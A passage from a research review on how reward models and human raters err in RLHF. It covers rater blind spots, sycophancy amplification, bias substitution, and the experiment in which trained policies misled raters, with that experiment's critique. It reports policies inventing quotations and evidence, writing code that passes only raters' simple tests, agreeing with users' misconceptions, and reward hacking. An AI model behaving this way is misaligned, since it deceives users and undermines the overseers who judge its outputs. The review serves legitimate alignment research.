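Squaring Z emphasizes outputs with very high or very low proxy scores. If human ratings rise with the proxy score at first and then level off, the highest-scoring outputs are rated lower than the earlier trend would predict. The first term is then negative, and the gain begins to slow. The second term adjusts for skew in the proxy scores, which changes how much KL distance a given shift in weight requires. In the example, B = −0.2 would lower the predicted gain at d = 0.10 from 0.22 to 0.20.

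Choi and colleagues tested the method on ratings of summaries (SummEval), machine translations (WMT MQM) and stories (OpenMEVA). One person's ratings served as the proxy and the other raters' average as the reference. In a fourth test, the language model GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores for the summaries. The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the outputs and predicted the gain on the rest. The table gives results at d = 0.10, in each dataset's own units.

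| Dataset | Average gain | Error using A alone | Error using A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, human proxy | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| SummEval, GPT-4o proxy | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| WMT MQM | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| OpenMEVA | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

The predictions were off by 4% to 17% of the average gain. A more flexible method, which fits a rising curve to the ratings, did about as well, so PACE's advantage is simplicity more than accuracy.

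The researchers ran their main tests only up to d = 0.10 and extended the two on SummEval to 0.20. These distances are very short, since best-of-2 alone moves a policy by about 0.19 nats and the summarization policies described above had moved 14 or more. A negative B means that gains are slowing, and the researchers warn against using it to predict a decline. PACE therefore cannot locate the peak of a human-rated curve. When the researchers trained an actual policy instead of reweighting fixed outputs, it achieved about half of the ideal gain at the same distance, as judged by another reward model.

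They also state that their reference J is "a held-out human aggregate, not an unobserved latent truth". The distinction matters most when one person's ratings predict everyone else's. Suppose each rating is the sum of three unrelated parts: true quality, a bias that all raters share, and an individual error. The covariance between one rater's ratings and the others' is then the variance of true quality plus the variance of the shared bias, and both raise A. If quality has a variance of 1 and the bias has a variance of 0.5, a third of the predicted human gain is a gain in the bias. Comparing raters with one another can't reveal this, because they all make the same mistake.

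### Confident wording

AlpacaFarm hints at what such a bias might look like. As training on human labels raised the win rate from 44% to 55%, the policy's average answer grew from 278 characters to more than 600. When asked who made Berlin, the starting policy replied that the German people did. The trained policy wrote a paragraph of history that credits "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", who was Germany's chancellor and never Berlin's mayor. The guidelines told raters to penalize invented facts, but the developers say it is unclear whether training made the answers more accurate.

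Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects which errors raters notice. They instructed five language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Crowdworkers who could not see the instructions marked which kinds of error, if any, each answer contained. They were supposed to check factual claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves.

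| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. Even if every error they reported was real, they would have accepted at least 43% of the wrong answers in the cautious style, 79% of those written without a style instruction and 91% of those in the assertive style. Assertive wording similarly reduced how often they noticed that an answer misrepresented the request.

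These rates are rough. The researchers checked 300 answers for each kind of error, spread over five styles, so the 24.6% probably represents only about 14 wrong answers. They could also see each answer's tone, and they describe their judgments as useful but not strictly unbiased. But the difference between the two columns is large enough that modest mistakes in those judgments would not remove it.

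Part of the trouble is that raters' general impression of an answer affects their specific judgments. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although the facts had not changed. Checking facts also takes effort, and hurried raters see little reason to do it when an answer sounds confident.

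The errors that raters did notice had only a modest effect on their overall approval. A separate group scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered these scores far more than a factual error did. Scores for assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, which could mean that raters reward confidence or that good answers sound confident.

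Whether RLHF exploits this preference is less clear. Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score, but the models also differ in many other ways, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. A convincing test would be to train the same starting policy with and without human feedback and compare the two resulting models.

### Swapped choices

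An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) casts doubt on whether developers can catch careless ratings by asking raters for their reasons. The experiment was on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's stated choice with another.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, they saw the selected answer on a new page and were asked to justify their choice in writing. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, labeled as their choice. Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases. The other 91% (95% interval 86% to 94%) went unnoticed or at least unmentioned.

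One participant chose an answer explaining that people came to associate the planet Venus with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which states that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

That case is not typical. Language models sorted the justifications, with manual checks, and 21% drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5% fitted the participant's original choice, and 35.5% were too vague to classify. Many people therefore seem to have remembered something of their choice without objecting to the swap. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, some only in a questionnaire afterwards.

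The 91% does not measure how often preference labels are wrong. The rater's original choice may have been correct, and ordinary labelling records that choice before anyone could swap it. A rater who overlooks a swap can still be good at spotting factual errors. However, the study weakens the case for checking raters by asking them to justify their choices or judge again. A plausible justification is poor evidence that a rater examined the answer, and a second judgment may depend on what the rater believes they said the first time. Anyone who estimates true quality by asking raters to reconsider should therefore avoid telling them their earlier choice.

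Wu also flipped training labels at random to test how unreliable choices affect a reward model. Flipping 10% of them lowered its accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels flipped, which leaves no information about preferences, the proxy's scores still rose as best-of-n selection got stronger, while scores from a reward model trained on the original labels did not improve. This experiment again used a learned model as the judge, and random flips don't imitate a blind spot, but the result shows that ordinary accuracy can be a poor indicator of bad labels.

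### Approval and quality

A human-rated curve measures H − P, while a gold-model experiment measures only G − P. The human-rated curve can therefore show when people don't see a reported gain, as with the ten points reported by AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators. It also shows when outputs have become so strange that raters reject them, as they did with the Reddit summaries.

The curve does not include the raters' own error, R* − H. Suppose training moved a policy from the cautious style to the assertive one in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. Raters would report errors in 2.2% of answers, down from 7.1%, while the researchers would find errors in 24.6%, up from 12.5%. Detecting this increase in errors requires checking the facts independently of the raters, as in trials with an answer key.

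## Which mistakes reward models share with people

A win rate or an average rating doesn't show which outputs people and a reward model each misjudge. Suppose a rater and a reward model each accept 20 of the same 100 wrong answers. If they accept the same 20, new labels from that rater won't correct the reward model, but if their sets don't overlap, the rater would catch every mistake the reward model makes. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by giving people and reward models the same outputs and comparing their judgments on each one.

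### Measuring overlap

Two accurate judges will agree often even if their errors are unrelated, so a raw agreement rate exaggerates how much they share. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a statistic called error consistency. They record whether each judge was right or wrong on each item. The observed agreement is the share of items on which both were right or both were wrong. If judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂ made their errors independently, the expected agreement would be p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The statistic is then

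κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A κ of 0 means the judges' errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same items. A negative κ means they tend to err on different items.

If two judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, for an expected agreement of 68%. If they instead agree on 90%, κ is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. Over 100 items, they would share 15 of the 20 errors each makes, compared with 4 by chance.

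When one judge is much more accurate than the other, κ can be low even if the weaker judge repeats all of the better one's mistakes. Suppose a rater is right on 90 of 100 items and a reward model on 60, and the reward model repeats all 10 of the rater's mistakes. The two agree on 70 items against an expected 58, so κ is only 0.29. It is therefore worth also reporting the share of each judge's errors that the other repeats. For multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors by this measure. It doesn't help with a choice between two answers, because there is only one wrong option.

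Geirhos and colleagues applied κ to people and image-recognition networks. The networks' errors overlapped with one another even more than people's did. κ between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks weren't trained on human ratings, so the result doesn't carry over directly to reward models. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports a similar contrast for current language models, which did best on mathematics and algorithms (98%) and worst on images (83%), while people showed the reverse order. That exam tests answering questions rather than judging answers, and its designers wrote the questions to make models fail.

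Measuring error consistency also requires known correct answers, which most preference data lack. Most comparisons of reward models with people therefore measure how often the two choose the same answer, whether or not it is right.

### Lists, length, jargon and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of this kind. The researchers studied five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had the language model GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, which differed mainly in that feature, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

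People judged 100 pairs per feature, with each pair's result decided by the majority of three judgments. Participants recruited online judged four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness because its questions about language-processing research required expertise. Four reward models trained on the same preference data then scored these pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with the added feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. A model can have the same skew as people and still be highly miscalibrated. For example, if people prefer the flattering version in only the first 50 of 100 pairs and the model prefers it in only the last 50, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair.

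Reward models favored long answers and jargon much more than people did. They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. They came closest to people on lists, with 12.6% miscalibration. Their skew on agreement with the user was similar to people's, but they still disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs.

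Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The κ formula works for choices as well as errors, and applying it to the published figures gives the following rough values.

| Added feature | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it | Disagreement | Disagreement expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | About 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% | 19% | 0.33 |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Slightly less | 40.6% | 50% | 0.19 |
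| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Over 50% | 48% | Zero or below |

People and reward models agree closely on lists largely because both nearly always chose the list. On jargon, knowing which version people preferred doesn't help predict which one a reward model will prefer.

The low κ for agreement with the user has to be read differently, because people hardly agreed among themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. By this measure, agreement on the sycophancy pairs was 74.1%, while three people tossing coins would average 75%. Participants could also vote for a tie, so the 75% is only a rough comparison, but no model could have closely matched such an unstable majority. The figures for jargon are more reliable, because the difference in skew is an average over all the pairs and doesn't depend on any single vote.

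The preference for jargon probably began as a small imbalance in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. Those answers may often have been better for other reasons. When the rewriting removed those other differences, people mostly rejected the jargon, but the reward models had learned to reward it. Across the five features, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so on average the models reversed human preferences rather than exaggerating them.

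Such errors can be corrected without better raters. The researchers added training pairs in which they had rewritten the rejected answer to contain the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people then fell by 17 percentage points on jargon and by about 23 on vagueness. It rose by 4 to 5 points on lists and on agreement with the user, though both increases were within the margin of error.

None of this measures blind spots directly, because people can prefer a feature without missing a mistake. The rewriting was meant to leave the content of each answer unchanged, so a person who picks the list has not missed an error. For the sycophancy pairs, GPT-4o was instructed to validate the user's perspective rather than to add false claims, so someone who prefers the result may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025),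 a review of how researchers measure sycophancy, points out that current studies do not examine how people perceive sycophantic answers.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A stricter test offers a choice between an answer that repeats a falsehood and one that corrects it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) built such a test from 266 common misconceptions. A user states each misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a helpful correction that explains why the user is wrong, and a sycophantic reply that agrees convincingly.

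The reward model, which was used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, had learned helpfulness from human comparisons and harmlessness from an AI system's comparisons. It preferred the sycophantic reply to the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the helpful correction to the sycophantic reply, but chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

Five crowdworkers without internet access then judged each pair of helpful correction and sycophantic reply. They also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which the researchers defined as those Claude 2 rated more likely to be true. This suggests that people and the language model share some errors.

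The overlap could still be smaller than these results suggest. Sharma and colleagues report how often people and the reward model chose the sycophantic reply at each level of difficulty, but not whether they did so on the same questions. The 95% figure can't be compared with people's choices, because the crowdworkers never saw the bare corrections. The test was also harder for the reward model than for people, because of how the researchers made the sycophantic replies persuasive. They sampled 4,096 replies for each misconception and kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest, which favours replies that such models overrate.

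A separate experiment tested whether the reward model could pick out a true reply among many false ones. A language model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, a perfect judge would have found a truthful reply about 75% of the time, but the Claude 2 reward model selected one only about 25% of the time. It chose truthful replies more often when the conversation it scored included a request for truthful answers, so some of its errors came from what it rewarded rather than from an inability to tell true replies from false ones.

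Sharma and colleagues also looked for the same tendency in ordinary training data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers in terms of 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict from those features which answer the raters had preferred. It was 71.3% accurate, compared with about 72% for a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, so the effect of training depends on how optimization weighs the raters' mild preference for agreement against their preference for truth.

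### From a bias in labels to a bias in the policy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when a preference for agreement grows during training. They start from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, described earlier, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ). For a given prompt, agreement with the user's false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r/λ) is higher among answers that agree with the belief than among answers that correct it. Under weak optimization, this happens when the agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

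The reward gap comes from the labels. If a share q of raters prefers the answer that agrees with the user, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly scores that answer log(q/(1 − q)) higher. The table shows the share of answers that agree with the user after training, assuming that 20% of the starting policy's answers agree and that answers of the same kind all earn the same reward.

| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
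|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 37% | 58% | 95% |

Both rows contain many mistaken labels. In the first, training nearly eliminates the mistake, although 30% of the raters make it. In the second, the trained policy agrees with the user more often than the raters preferred. Strong optimization acts somewhat like a majority vote, reducing errors that a minority of raters make and magnifying errors that most of them make.

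The comparison with voting is only approximate, because the size of each preference also matters. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of agreeing answer. Raters prefer each of nine kinds to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth only 1% of the time, perhaps because it is absurd. The majority favours agreement in nine of the ten comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak optimization slightly favours correction. Strong optimization can favour agreement again, because exp(r/λ) gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers, which are the nine plausible kinds.

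Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The answers that endorsed the error earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n selection chose more sycophantic answers as n grew, while on the others it chose more truthful ones. Averaging over all prompts would have mixed the two effects. This difference between prompts may also explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimization increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

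The 30% to 40% figure may be too low for errors that language models make unprompted. The model that wrote the answers was instructed to endorse the mistake, and *RewardBench 2* found that reward models detect deliberately induced factual errors more easily than unprompted ones.

Whether the gaps come from raters is less certain. The theory attributes them to the labels, but it assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any preferences. The experiment used existing reward models and didn't ask people to judge the same answers. Shapira and colleagues offer a testable conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. That preference would be a blind spot in the strict sense. The raters in the test by Sharma and colleagues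 were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the test may understate how often raters who hold a misconception miss the error.

### Errors from pretraining

The earlier contrast between a reward model that favours "Love" and one that favours "Freedom" is part of a wider pattern. Christian and colleagues used reward models to score words from psychologists' lists as answers to 54 versions of the question about the best or worst thing ever. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about achieving one's own goals, such as "success," while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends." Before any preference training, the probabilities that the original language models gave these words already differed in the same way.

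The gap shrank slowly with more preference data. The researchers trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons and needed roughly 100,000 to remove most of it. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Two reward models trained elsewhere on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, though their training method was designed to preserve abilities of the original language model. All these results come from very short answers to questions with no right answer. They show that pretraining affects a reward model's values, but they don't measure how many factual errors it causes.

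A reward model can share a mistake with its raters without having learned it from them. Language models learn from human writing, which contains human misconceptions. A reward model could pick up a popular health myth in pretraining and overrate answers that repeat it, even if its raters never saw such an answer. Raters who believe the myth would approve of those answers too. A policy can exploit the error wherever the reward model learned it, but the source matters to developers because better-informed raters would help only if their new labels cover the subject.

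Studies of language models as judges suggest that models share many errors with one another that they don't share with people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of model that graded work against written criteria agreed with each other more than with human raters' labels. The paper lists several possible reasons, including shared training, raters' unwritten conventions and disagreement among the raters, but its data cannot separate them. Some of the model errors it counts could therefore be mistakes by the raters.

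The match with people also depends on the task. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five language models agreed with three people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other on questions about cultural facts, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective sets of criteria. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that, on open-ended requests, reward models give quite different scores to answers that people rate as about equally good. These differences are the reward models' own errors rather than copies of human ones, and optimization can exploit them.

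### When one bias replaces another

Developers who discover a bias often subtract a penalty for it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues, for example, derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a policy more sycophantic. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that such a correction can push optimization towards another bias. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. Each column of the table averages four training runs.

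| | No deduction | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Without the penalty, training left both confidence and accuracy near their starting values. Lamparth and colleagues explain that uncertain answers tend to be longer because they contain qualifications, and that reward models tend to score qualifications low. A length penalty therefore adds a second incentive to drop them.

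Accuracy under the largest deduction is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52%. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, so the policy became overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the decline, but not that growing confidence was the reason. Anyone can see that an answer is too long, but Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlooked most factual errors in assertive answers. A length penalty could therefore replace a flaw that raters notice with one that they miss. Nobody has tested this yet, since the experiment involved no human raters.

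Standard checks would not have revealed the problem. Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution. Even knowing the true quality of every answer in the set would not be enough, because the outcome also depends on the starting policy. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test set, but different starting policies. The correction succeeds cleanly in one, succeeds but increases another bias in a second, and fails in the other two. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

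They also re-examined a published correction for length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average correlation between score and length, measured over all prompts together, from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the correction raised the average correlation to 0.12.

The same limit applies to the comparisons of reward models with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten answers that no policy had optimized. The sycophantic replies that Sharma and colleagues tested are closer to what optimization produces, because choosing the best of 4,096 moves a policy by about 7.3 nats. But those replies came from a model instructed to be sycophantic. Neither study showed people what a policy produces after long training against the reward model.

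Suppose a reward model overrates 100 equally likely wrong answers, of which raters would reject 80 and approve 20. If the model scores the 20 half a point higher than the other 80, optimization with λ = 0.2 multiplies the likelihood of each, relative to the other 80, by about 12. The share of these errors that fool raters would then rise from 20% to about 75%. If the model scores the 20 half a point lower, that share would fall to about 2%. In both cases, the overlap between the model's mistakes and the raters', measured on the original 100 answers, is 20%.

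## Experiments that check raters against known answers

Comparing a reward model's verdicts with people's on a fixed set of answers shows which mistakes they share, but not which of those mistakes a policy will exploit in training. To find out, researchers have to measure the proxy score P, rater approval H and true quality R* for the same policy before and after training. Tasks with known answers make this possible because the answer key supplies R* without relying on the raters.

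Training almost always raises P. The table shows what a rise in P can mean, depending on the other two.

| Rater approval (H) | True quality (R*) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The outputs improved and raters noticed |
| Falls | Falls | The policy exploits errors that raters can see |
| Rises | Stays flat or falls | The policy exploits errors that raters miss |
| Stays flat or falls | Rises | The outputs improved but raters can't tell |

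A human-rated curve fills in only the first column, and a gold-model experiment fills in neither. Even with both columns, the third row is not quite proof of an exploited blind spot, since approval could also rise because raters recognise more of the right answers. The false positive rate rules out that explanation because it counts only wrong outputs. The comparison has to use the same questions before and after training, because if training fixes the easy questions, the remaining wrong answers are on hard ones, where raters would make more mistakes anyway.

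### Two tasks with an answer key

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, recorded all three quantities on reading comprehension and programming.

The reading questions come from the QuALITY dataset. Each concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The researchers kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answer. The policy had to pick an option and write an argument for it.

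The programming problems come from the APPS benchmark, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, using three different rewards.

| Task | What the policy was rewarded for |
|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | A high score from a reward model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments (8,525 examples) |
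| Reading, general reward | A high score from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests for the problem |

The programming reward is a hand-written rule because no large set of human ratings existed. In a pilot study, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, and the researchers designed the rule to imitate this habit. The rule predicted raters' verdicts better (a correlation of 0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49), and almost as well as one rater's verdicts predicted another's (0.63).

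Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per item and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and dismissed those who did badly in practice rounds, including some who agreed with whatever the policy wrote. Raters didn't know which policy had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

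Raters earned more for being right. A reading verdict paid $3 if correct and $1.50 if not. For programs, the payment also depended on stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Paid if right | Paid if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A rater with probability p of being right can expect to earn 1 + 8p dollars by claiming full confidence and 2 + 2p dollars by claiming 75%. Full confidence pays more whenever p is above one in six, so even a rater who guesses by tossing a coin earns more on average by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. The payments were the same for both policies, so they are unlikely to explain a difference between them.

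### More approval without more right answers

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, while approval rose in all of them.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

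The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per setting. This avoids comparing easy questions with hard ones. Each question in the reading task has only one wrong option, so raters saw the same wrong answer before and after training, but with a different argument for it. The rise of about 24 points on this task is therefore an effect of the arguments.

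With 100 questions, the standard error of each difference is about 7 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain rises of 18 to 24 points. Error rates went up for most raters, not just a gullible few (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming). The programming evidence is the weakest, since 90% means nine people out of ten and the result barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

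The raters didn't put in less effort either. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both policies. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Approval alone would have badly understated the change. If about half of the reading answers were wrong, accepting 24 points more of them adds about 12 points to overall approval. With the task-specific reward, approval rose by only 6, so raters must also have accepted fewer of the right answers. A human-rated curve would have shown a modest improvement, while the raters had become worse than a coin toss at telling right from wrong. (The 58.5% error rate is slightly harsh, because the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection.)

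### How the wrong outputs persuaded people

Both reading policies invented evidence. Before training, this evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments stayed consistent and the invented evidence supported their conclusions. In one question about open-access journals, the trained policy backed the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. The rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

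Programs became harder to read after training. Wrong ones had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters resorted to running tests. These programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the program from before training passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure let a rater spot a missing condition. The program from after training passed only 32.6%. The rater couldn't follow it, wrote three tests, saw it pass them all and approved it.

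Wen and colleagues describe this as hacking the raters' tests. A milder explanation is that the policy learned to handle simple inputs, which are also the ones raters try. The raters were wrong either way, but the milder explanation doesn't require the policy to have any special skill at deceiving people.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the policy's internal activations. Their detector did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. Success at finding a planted flaw may therefore be little evidence that a detector can find one that a policy learned without anyone intending it.

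### Training on the true answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether any reinforcement learning would have made the outputs more convincing. They trained policies on R* itself, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test, and had raters judge the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

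On the reading task, raters often chose "unsure" because the arguments remained unconvincing. This points to a weakness in the comparison, because the true reward differs from the reward models in two ways: it is based on the right answer, and it doesn't depend on the argument. The control run therefore shows that the choice of reward matters, but not that the harmful part of the reward came from human mistakes.

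*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* reports an earlier OpenAI experiment in which a policy was rewarded only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Contractors had 45 seconds to check each solution, and they became slower and less accurate as training went on. The policy had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. This resembles the reading half of the control run. A true reward doesn't encourage the policy to deceive anyone or to make its solutions easy to check.

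The same experiment tested whether errors that fool a small model also fool people. Over successive rounds of the game described earlier, contractors got worse at spotting the "sneaky" model's wrong solutions. This suggests that machines and people share some blind spots, although the researchers warn that this pilot study had design flaws.

### The re-examination

Wen and colleagues present their method as a standard training pipeline, and much of their paper's importance depends on the pipeline being standard. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and concluded that it was far from standard.

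The reward models for the reading task scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. Without the passage, they couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. The original paper's appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission.

The policy saw very little of the passage either. The code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The critics had GPT-4o check the shortened text, and it judged that roughly 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. In their reproduction, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the published starting model picked B for 88.5% of questions. Training can hardly make such a policy more accurate, though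 it can improve the policy's arguments for whichever option it picks.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the general-reward experiment. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. They also ran a version with the new model and prompts but without the full passage.

| Run | Passage | Model and prompts | Accuracy during training |
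|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Old | About 52% to about 50% |
| Partly repaired | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | New | Stays near chance |
| Fully repaired | Complete for both | New | 49% to 72% |

Access to the passage clearly accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The size of the gain depends somewhat on how one measures it, since a training curve in the appendix runs from 36% to 70%. Nobody can run the missing combination of the old model with complete passages, because Llama 2 reads at most 4,096 tokens and the average passage is longer.

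The critics define reward hacking as a rise in P together with a fall in R*, and by this definition it had already disappeared in the partly repaired run. But that run doesn't contradict the original finding that raters accepted more wrong answers while accuracy stayed about the same. This was possible because accuracy was near chance, so there were many wrong answers for raters to accept. Only a new human study could show whether the arguments had become more persuasive, and the critics did not run one.

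They also did not repeat the programming experiment or retrain with the task-specific reward, though they see no reason why that reward would escape the same problems. Each of their runs needed eight high-end processors for about three days, which strained an academic budget. They found milder faults in the code for the programming experiment. It cut off the problem statement in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

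The original authors replied in a version of the critique that appeared on an online forum in December 2025. They say that flaws in the reward were part of the design, and that they never prompted the policy to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They say they withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. They also point out that popular training software routinely shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

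This is a fair defence of their intentions, but it does little to show that the experiment was realistic. A rater with three minutes and the passage can at least search for a quotation, and the reward model could not. The paper cites earlier studies in which human judges also lacked the full text, but Chandna and colleagues note that the judges in one of them had a tool that verified quotations. The reward model could therefore check less than the people it stood in for. This makes the reading experiment more like the simulations with planted flaws, except that real people judged the result.

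### What remains of the finding

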